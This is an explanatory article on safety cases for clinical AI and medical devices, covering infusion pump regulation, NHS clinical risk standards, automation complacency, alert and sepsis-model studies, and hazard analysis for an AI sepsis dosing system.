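# Safety cases for medical AI: showing before deployment that a system can be stopped, audited and overridden

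## What a safety case is and how it came to medicine

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1960s. Railways, offshore oil companies and the armed forces followed, often after serious accidents. Medicine adopted it late, starting with hospital software in 2009 and infusion pumps in 2010. Researchers and health services are now applying it to clinical artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from data to detect illness, predict its course or recommend treatment.

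Later authors tend to borrow their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, report that it requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe enough for one particular application and context. A safety case for an infusion pump therefore has to cover a pump with certain users in a certain kind of ward. If a hospital moves the pump from adult wards to a neonatal unit, someone has to make the argument again. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that developers should start the safety case when they start designing and revise it until they retire the system.

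### The parts, in one example

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they reach the American market, names three main elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is the information that supports the claim, such as test data, analysis, established facts or expert opinion. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and how confident a reader can be in that conclusion. A case also needs a context, meaning who will use the system and under what conditions, and it rests on assumptions, which the argument takes for granted.

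Suppose a hospital wants to introduce smart infusion pumps. These deliver drugs at a programmed rate and check each dose against a "drug library", a list of limits that the hospital's own staff compile. One danger is that a nurse types an extra zero when setting up heparin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding in overdose. The part of the safety case that deals with this danger might look like this:

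| Part | Content in the heparin example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A keying error is acceptably unlikely to give a patient ten times the intended dose of heparin. |
| Context | Adult wards of one hospital; one pump model and software version; nurses with training on it. |
| Argument | The pump will not start above the library's upper limit. That limit is lower than ten times the smallest dose the wards prescribe, so the pump will refuse any tenfold error. |
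| Evidence | Bench tests of the limit; a pharmacist's check of the library entry; a simulated-ward trial in which nurses program the pump while colleagues interrupt them. |
| Assumptions | All wards stock the same concentration of heparin; library updates reach every pump; nurses do not routinely bypass the library. |

A full case arranges many such pieces in layers. A broad claim at the top ("this pump is safe on these wards") rests on narrower claims, which rest on still narrower ones, down to things a person can test or inspect.

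The assumptions need as much attention as the tests. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) also uses smart pumps as its example, following a national investigation of the devices in England. It suggests that hospitals audit the pumps' event logs to see whether staff override the limits more often than anticipated. If nurses bypass the library on one infusion in five, the heparin argument no longer holds, even though every bench test remains valid.

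A hazard is a situation that can harm a patient if nothing controls it, such as a pump set to ten times the right dose. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A risk control is anything that reduces either one, such as the library's upper limit. Controls can also create hazards. The pump problems FDA lists include dose limits that do not fit the treatment, so that staff have to work around them, and warnings so frequent that users ignore them.

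### Test reports, checklists and arguments

Device makers produce plenty of safety documents even without a safety case. An engineer writing in MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms* recalls being assigned to build a safety case for a pump in 2017 and wondering what it could add to the team's existing design documentation, risk files and verification reports. Sujan and Habli compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains what the results mean, how far they support the conclusion and where they fall short. Without that explanation, readers who see only passed tests must work out for themselves whether the tests covered the dangers that matter.

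A checklist has a different weakness. According to Sujan and Habli, there are more than a thousand standards for medical devices, many of which deal with a single hazard such as electrical safety. A manufacturer that meets them has satisfied requirements that other people drew from past experience. This works well for familiar technology but badly when technology changes faster than the standards do.

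Regulators who rely on safety cases usually take a "goal-based" approach. They set out what a company must achieve and leave the company to show how. In Britain the goal is typically to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a company must consider every reasonable way of reducing a risk, including ways that no standard mentions. It must also justify any departure from a relevant standard.

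This flexibility requires a good deal of judgement from everyone involved. Sujan and colleagues found that the shift to goals had at times confused the industries concerned, partly over what "reasonably practicable" meant, and that regulators needed training as much as companies did. Healthcare also lacks an agreed notion of acceptable risk. A hospital with a fixed budget and an ageing population to treat cannot simply copy a chemical plant's rule, and Sujan and Habli want health systems to work out their own.

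### From Windscale to the Nimrod

Accidents prompted most of the early adoption of safety cases. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957. The King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 prompted their adoption on the railways. After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore. Cullen thought operators should write a safety case primarily to assure themselves that their systems were safe, and secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

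In 1996 the Ministry of Defence revised Defence Standard 00-56, its safety standard for equipment, and made the safety case an essential part of what it bought. Requirements for ships, aircraft and land systems followed.

The method's most notorious failure was also in defence. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, despite a safety case that outside contractors had prepared in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss, recalled that this work had produced "a large amount of paper", while a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s had raised no alarm. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where people write the case to confirm a decision they have already made. A Health Foundation report, *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, warned that the same could happen in hospitals if the wrong people wrote the cases,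 away from everyday practice.

Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve safety outcomes. One reason is that catastrophes such as the loss of an aircraft are too rare for anyone to measure a rule's effect on them. Another is that practice varies widely, and advocates seldom specify which benefits they expect or how safety cases would produce them. Regulators have mostly adopted the method because it seemed a good idea. Researchers could in principle test it better in medicine than in other industries, because patients are harmed often enough to measure its effect.

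### Infusion pumps in the United States

By 2010 infusion pumps had a bad record. Between 2005 and 2009 FDA received reports of more than 56,000 adverse events and 710 deaths involving infusion devices, according to Sujan (2013). These reports didn't show that the devices caused the harm, but there were so many that FDA looked for a pattern.

The most frequent complaints about infusion pumps concerned software error messages, confusing controls and instructions, broken components, failing batteries and alarms, and delivery of too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers sometimes could not find the fault and recorded the problem as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these problems to design flaws that the manufacturer could have corrected before selling the pump. FDA therefore wanted to see the reasoning behind a design as well as the test results. It published draft guidance in April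 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014.

The request fitted into an existing procedure. Most infusion pumps reach the American market through a premarket notification known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale: as safe and effective, and raising no different questions of safety. FDA recommended that manufacturers of new or modified pumps submit this information in the form of a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case. The top claim had to cover the pump's intended users and conditions of use. Below it, the manufacturer had to argue that it had dealt adequately with the causes of four system hazards:

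- infusion delivery error, where the pump delivers the right drug at the wrong time, in the wrong dose or to the wrong site;
- incorrect therapy, where the patient gets the wrong substance;
- biological or chemical contamination;
- traumatic injury, such as burns, electric shock or air in the bloodstream.

FDA then listed possible causes under eight headings, from electrical faults to errors in use. Examples include a stuck key that enters the wrong dose and a pump mounted so far above the patient that the drug flows in by gravity. Each manufacturer also had to analyse its own design for causes not on the list. FDA counted the patient, the user, the network and the surroundings as parts of the pump system, so a manufacturer had to account for a nurse's predictable mistakes.

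Some of FDA's advice came from its experience of reviewing such cases. The agency suggested that manufacturers make a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that their search for hazards was complete. It also advised them to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control, show that each control worked in the finished device, and justify the pass marks they chose for their tests. FDA's reviewers would compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use.

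The guidance is not binding. FDA states in it that "should" means recommended, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The lack of follow-up is a larger gap. Sujan and Habli noted that, as of 2021, nobody had evaluated how the guidance affected the rate of adverse events, although that rate was the reason FDA wrote it.

### Two standards for the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) started with software, and since 2009 it has had two clinical risk management standards for health IT. They are now known as DCB0129 and DCB0160, after the Data Coordination Board that published them. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the hospital or other care organisation that deploys it. Both cover far more than AI, including electronic patient records and software that supports clinical decisions.

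The two standards involve similar work. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the officer's tasks, which may include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that a risk is under control, and writing or reviewing the key documents. These include the hazard log, a running register of hazards with the risk and controls for each, and the clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and its evidence.

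A manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but every deployer needs its own DCB0160 assessment. This division makes sense because a supplier can show that its prescribing software calculates doses correctly, but cannot know that one hospital's wards lose their network connection at night or that another stocks a drug at an unusual concentration. Sujan and Habli cite a review of safety cases submitted to NHS Digital, then the national IT body, in which many deploying organisations struggled to define what their software did and how it fitted into local care.

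Compliance is poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital tools each used and how many had safety cases. Of these, 204 replied, and 147 gave enough data to calculate a compliance rate. In the median NHS trust, 24.5% of tools had safety cases under both standards. Across all the tools with usable data, about 70% had no documented assurance. Because the figures count documents, they are weak evidence of how well risks are controlled. Some trusts may have assessed a tool and lost the record, and a safety case on file may be a bad one. But the figures do show that a hospital can run most of its software for years without the required safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that no central body monitors compliance.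 In the nuclear industry, by contrast, operators must submit their safety cases to a regulator.

The legal duty is also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, according to the background material to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes in the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 will allow revised standards to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

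That revision is unfinished. The current texts, version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. NHS England announced a review in December 2024, partly because of AI, and held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and all named the governance of AI as a gap. NHS England accepts that AI brings risks which the current standards "do not adequately address". NHS England (2026) then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September. By early December 2026 it had published neither a response nor a revised standard, so hospitals deploying clinical AI still work from the 2018 texts.

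### Software that advises and software that acts

The claims a safety case for clinical AI has to prove depend heavily on whether a clinician or the software makes the decision. Decision support software advises a clinician, who then decides. An autonomous system's output takes clinical effect without a clinician reviewing that case first.

A project at the Welsh Ambulance Service illustrates the difference. Emergency call operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute of delay to defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, planned a clinical safety case for an AI system that listens to calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. The system is decision support, and the operator remains responsible for the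 final decision. The safety argument has to cover the model and also whether an operator under pressure will notice the alert and judge it sensibly. It also has to cover the setting, where some callers speak Welsh. Because there are few Welsh calls to train on, the developer must show separately that the system can handle them.

If the same software sent out an ambulance by itself, it would be autonomous. The operator could no longer catch a wrong output before it took effect, so the safety case would need some other control.

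For either kind of system, part of the argument concerns what happens when the model is wrong. Three properties matter most here, and together they are called controllability. A system is stoppable if someone can halt it in time and leave the patient safe. FDA's list of pump hazards includes failures of both conditions: a broken keypad that prevents a nurse from stopping the pump, and an infusion that ends too early because the nurse paused it and forgot to restart it. A system is auditable if its records allow a third party to reconstruct what it saw, what it produced and what people then did. It is overridable if a person can reject or reverse an output before it harms the patient, and in practice does so when needed.

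## Why an accurate model can still be unsafe to deploy

Most published evidence about clinical AI concerns how often a model is right. In accuracy validation, researchers run the model on patient records or written cases and report how many of its outputs match the accepted answers. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026) reviewed 43 publications, of which 31 described or benchmarked model outputs and only two were randomised trials.

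A safety case needs evidence of accuracy, but it also has to deal with the occasions when the model is wrong. Someone may notice the error in time, a dose limit may block it, or it may reach the patient. The field has not settled on a term for the properties of the whole system that limit harm in those cases, but "structural safety" is a convenient label. Controllability is a large part of it. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) use "trust" for much the same idea. They treat it as a property of the system rather than the model, and argue that accuracy scores "do not capture what actually determines safe clinical use".

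### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula connects the two kinds of evidence:

*expected harms = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × chance that an uncaught error harms*

The harm a model causes depends on its error rate, the share of errors not caught, and the chance that an uncaught error does damage. Accuracy validation measures only the error rate, while structural safety determines the other two. A clinician who rejects a wrong output lowers the share not caught, and a pump that blocks a tenfold dose lowers the chance that an uncaught error does damage. Without audit records, a hospital cannot tell how many errors went uncaught.

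Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems and expects to use the one it picks 1,000 times. For the last row of the table, suppose also that one uncaught error in ten injures a patient.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Errors in 1,000 uses | 20 | 50 |
| Share of errors not caught | 90% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors | 18 | 5 |
| Expected harms | 1.8 | 0.5 |

System A is more accurate than System B, but it harms more than three times as many patients. Staff catch two of System A's 20 errors, and would have to catch 15 for it to harm as few patients as System B.

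*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) also models the final output as wrong only if the AI errs and the person checking it fails to notice. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar, hopeful calculation. If a person catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI catches 60%, both will miss the same hazard only 8% of the time. That figure assumes their mistakes are unrelated. If the fractures that are hard for the radiologist to see are also hard for the software, the true figure could be as high as 20%.

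A model that errs in 2% of all cases may make most of those errors in newborns, who are also the patients most likely to be injured by an error. A safety case therefore has to estimate the risk separately for each hazard and for each group of patients whose risk differs.

### People check a reliable system less

A more serious weakness of the formula is that its terms depend on each other. Suppose the developer of System B cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%. If staff still let 10% of errors through, the number of uncaught errors falls from five to two. But staff who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. If they let 25% through, the hospital is back to five uncaught errors, and above 25% the more accurate version is more dangerous than the original.

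*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a sensible worker who knows the AI's error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of a missed error. As the AI improves, the worker checks less, by just enough to keep the rate of missed errors constant. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to clean up after one that slips through. Errors then slip through in about 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI errs in 2% of them or 20%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no safer until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

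*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which people and AI together do better as the AI improves, provided that people know how good it is. If they overrate it, joint performance can fall over some range as the AI improves. Lijo tested overtrust in an experiment, using AI reviewers in place of people. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafting AI made a tenth of the errors it really made, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

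In the best-known experiment with people, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose test scores supplied the right answers. Some recruiters got recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and all of them knew which they had. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed the recommendations more readily, and made less accurate decisions than those with the worse one. Recruiters are not clinicians, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists also misread far more mammograms when a simulated AI misled them.

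*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites older work in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. This may be partly because a reliable system rarely fails. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who searched images for a target missed it more often when few images contained one. In one version of the task, where 10% of images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. A person checking a system that errs 2% of the time is looking for even rarer events.

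The risk of overreliance doesn't mean that hospitals should prefer worse models. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports a simulation fitted to data on how far people rely on AI. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the tendency to accept its advice rose by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Total errors fell sharply, from 41% to 9% for novices on the most complex tasks. These results come from a simulation that stops at 90% accuracy, and complacency is likely to be worst with systems that almost never fail. Still, they are a reason not to assume that human carelessness always cancels out technical progress.

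In a safety case, a measured catch rate applies to only one version of a system. If the developer releases a more accurate version, the hospital has to measure the rate again, preferably after staff have had a few months to get used to it.

### When a correct prediction does harm

The formula also leaves out harm that starts with a correct output. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such harm is possible. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare patients side effects that are not worth enduring, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours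 also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would help.

Some invented numbers show why nobody would notice the harm. Suppose the centre used to treat all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without treatment. Of the fast group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The new policy leaves the fast group untreated, so 20 more patients die. The usual score for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 before the policy to 0.75 afterwards, because more of the patients with a poor forecast now die.

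Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. If it identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them successfully, fewer of those patients suffer the predicted outcome. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might therefore withdraw this useful model and keep the harmful one.

The proof covers a simplified setting, with a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models with good scores in simulations with ordinary treatment effects. An override button would not help much, since a doctor who checked the prediction would find it correct. The mistake is in the rule that turns the prediction into a treatment decision, so the safety case has to justify that rule as well as the model.

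### A trial of kidney alerts

A large American trial suggests that even a simple, accurate warning can be risky. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients, but staff record fewer than half of cases. Many hospitals have therefore installed automatic alerts, assuming that telling doctors about the injury can only help.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on 6,030 adults in six hospitals. The software used a fixed rule rather than AI. It identified patients by a standard definition of acute kidney injury, a set rise in creatinine, which is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. When a clinician opened the record of a patient who met the definition, the software randomly assigned that patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group,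 a pop-up then appeared to anyone authorized to give orders for the patient. It linked to suggested tests but gave no advice specific to that patient.

Accuracy was hardly an issue. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, and laboratory errors explained all 11 cases.

The alerts only slightly changed what doctors did. For example, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in usual care. The alerts made no detectable difference to patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury.

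However, the results differed between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in usual care (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues call the finding of extra deaths "hypothesis generating", which seems right. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large (P=0.003), and adjusting for differences between the patients shrank it without removing it. The death rate in the same two hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, so the usual-care group's rate was not unusually low. However, the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. They also looked for a mechanism and found none. Extra fluids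 did not explain the deaths, nor did drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts.

They suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more urgent care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. They also suggest that the large hospitals may have had safeguards, for example against wrong drug doses, that the smaller ones lacked. If this last explanation is correct, the same accurate alert was dangerous only in the hospitals without those safeguards.

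Two ethics boards had classed the trial as minimal risk and waived patients' consent. An independent board reviewed the safety data four times but did not analyze the hospitals separately, so a problem confined to two of them was easy to miss.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were linked to less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but not to lower mortality. Results seem to depend a good deal on the type of study. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised trials had reported better outcomes, while the three randomised trials had been less encouraging.

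The design of the alert may matter too. In the same group's second trial, alerts went to the doctors of patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reported that doctors stopped more of those drugs, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 participants.

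### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model illustrates the reverse problem, because hospitals adopted it widely before outsiders had checked its accuracy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

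In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on records from 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

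Even that overstates the benefit, because doctors had already spotted many of the same patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

The two AUCs differed largely because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but that its definition was not the one that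 matters to patients. Epic replied, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would also cause the model to miss even more cases.

Results elsewhere were mostly similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients or stays, with very large differences between sites. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and at least one hospital switched the model off.

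In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. False alarms remain a problem, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

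The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. They did not measure whether patients did any better. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Controls cannot rescue a poor model

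Accuracy still matters. The British public ranks it first, and there are good reasons to agree. A model that guessed at random would help nobody, even if clinicians prevented any harm by catching every error.

Staff who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one. In the earlier example, they catch two errors from System A and 45 from System B. In each of those 45 cases, a clinician has to work out what to do without useful help from the software. That is a serious loss if the hospital bought the system because its staff struggle with these cases, and the harm formula does not include it.

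Safeguards that rely on staff also become less effective when a model is inaccurate. Staff who receive seven false alarms for every true one start to ignore alerts, so the share of errors that nobody catches eventually rises. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeat alerts, but add that doing so "cannot improve alert accuracy". A hospital would do better to reject a model like the first Epic version than to build elaborate safeguards around it.

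### What each kind of evidence can show

A safety case therefore needs evidence that the model is accurate enough to be worth using, and separate evidence that the system around it limits the harm from the errors that remain.

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past records | Whether the model can tell sick patients from well ones in those data | Whether it works in another hospital, or whether acting on it helps |
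| Accuracy in the hospital that will use it | Whether performance carries over, and how many alerts staff will face | Whether patients do better |
| Accuracy after deployment | Whether the scores have changed | Whether a change is good or bad for patients |
| Tests with planted errors, and stopping drills | How many errors staff catch, and whether the system stops safely | Whether the model is useful, or how staff will behave after a year without an error |
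| A randomised trial | Whether patients do better or worse on average | Why, or whether another version or hospital would get the same result |

Rare failures are hard to detect with any of these methods. Lijo calculates that an auditor would have to check 352 outputs, and find every one correct, to show with 95% confidence that a model errs in no more than 0.85% of cases. Harm confined to a few sites is similarly hard to detect in a trial. Wilson and colleagues enrolled more than 6,000 patients but could not determine whether their alerts had caused deaths at two of the six hospitals.

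## How the argument is built, shown on a sepsis treatment system

Sepsis can make a patient's blood pressure fall so low that the organs fail. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they have no agreed way to choose the doses. Researchers have trained AI systems to recommend doses, and two teams have published parts of a safety case for such a system. Unlike the Epic model, which only warned that a patient might have sepsis, these systems recommend treatment, so a wrong output can harm the patient as soon as someone acts on it.

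Both systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. Here the program learns from past patients' records. Each action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the main reward depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers can build the argument for a model like this with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

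1. Scoping: describe the model's job and surroundings, and decide which of the whole system's safety requirements apply to it.
2. Requirements: turn those into targets that the model can pass or fail.
3. Data: show that the training and test data are good enough for those targets.
4. Learning: train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verification: test the model on data that its developers have not used.
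6. Deployment: show that the model still meets the requirements inside the real system, and monitor it there.

Each stage has a template argument with blanks for the details of the system. Developers go through the stages more than once, since they may have to go back for more data if a test fails at stage 5.

AMLAS covers only the model, so someone must first analyse the hazards of the whole system. It works best for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. Paterson and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Sepsis dosing is a hard test of the method because nobody knows what the right dose was for each past patient.

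In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* asks manufacturers to involve clinicians at stages such as describing the care pathway, checking the data and testing the installed system. It also warns that a model may score well overall and still fail on a rare condition that hardly appears in its data.

### From workflow to hazard

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) begins with stage 1, mapping the clinical workflow. The doctor decides on doses of fluid and vasopressor before seeing the AI's recommendation, then makes the final decision considering both. A nurse gives the drugs and adjusts them at the bedside.

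Most advisory systems show their recommendation before the doctor decides. Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that later studies could measure how far the AI changes doctors' minds, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They expect hospitals to stop asking for the doctor's decision first once the system has earned trust. That seems risky, because the hospital would lose its best evidence on whether doctors still think for themselves, just when the system's good record gives them a reason to rely on it.

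Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then looked for hazards using SHARD, a method in which a team asks what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. For vasopressors they found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a late dose, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They set "early" aside because researchers still disagree about whether to start vasopressors sooner.

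Jia and colleagues fully analysed the sudden change in dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new dose acts quickly. A sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Clinicians therefore normally change the dose in small steps.

SHARD is one of several methods a team could use. NHS Digital suggests all the methods in this table except the last.

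| Method | How it works | A question it could raise about sepsis dosing |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) | The team asks how each step of a process could depart from its design. | What if a blood result arrives after the model has recommended a dose? |
| SHARD (software hazard analysis and resolution in design) | This is HAZOP adapted to information flowing through computer systems. | What if the model receives another patient's results? |
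| SWIFT (structured what-if technique) | The team works quickly through "what if" and "how could" questions. | What if two patients get worse at once? |
| FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) | The team maps how people and technology work together in practice, including how the work varies. | When do nurses change a dose before the doctor has written the order? |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | The team treats people and software as controllers, and looks for actions that are unsafe to take, omit or mistime. | Why might a doctor keep a dose that the AI got wrong? |

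The choice of method affects what a team finds. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, rate five approaches by how explicitly each addresses clinician–AI interaction. They rate AMLAS as minimal, HAZOP and SHARD as moderate, and STPA as explicit. They use STPA themselves, so they are not neutral, but the sepsis work partly supports their ratings. Jia and colleagues listed 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, including a kinked line and a nurse's arithmetic error. Automation bias appears as an example within one of these causes, but the analysis does not cover what would make a tired doctor more or less likely to accept a bad dose.

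### From hazard to requirement

Five of the 19 causes lay in the model: the patient data it used, its reward, its cost function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), its settings and its training data. At stage 2, the team turned these into requirements. The main one was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice", and five supporting requirements dealt with the causes.

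The main requirement has no number in it, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a model meets it. Paterson and colleagues give a more exact requirement in an example about self-driving cars. The software must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres of the car.

Jia and colleagues counted a change in vasopressor dose as sudden, and therefore hazardous, if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between one step and the next. The model chooses among five dose levels, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 in the same units, so only a jump between no drug and the highest level is large enough. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746 and is not counted, although it would be almost as abrupt for the patient.

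### Data, redesign and test

For stage 3, Paterson and colleagues want evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Both sepsis teams used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. Relevance is a concern because Jia and colleagues built their workflow on British sepsis protocols. A British hospital would need to show that its patients, drugs and treatment practices are similar enough to those in the Boston data.

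Jia and colleagues started from other researchers' published model. They checked it on the records of 2,160 patients they had kept out of its training, and looked for the largest change in vasopressor dose each patient would have faced. Their clinicians had made a sudden change in 60 cases (3%), while the model recommended one in 756 (35%).

A team that looked only at estimated survival could easily have missed this. Nothing in the model's reward or cost function penalized sudden changes in dose, and the model had no direct record of how much a new dose would differ from the last one.

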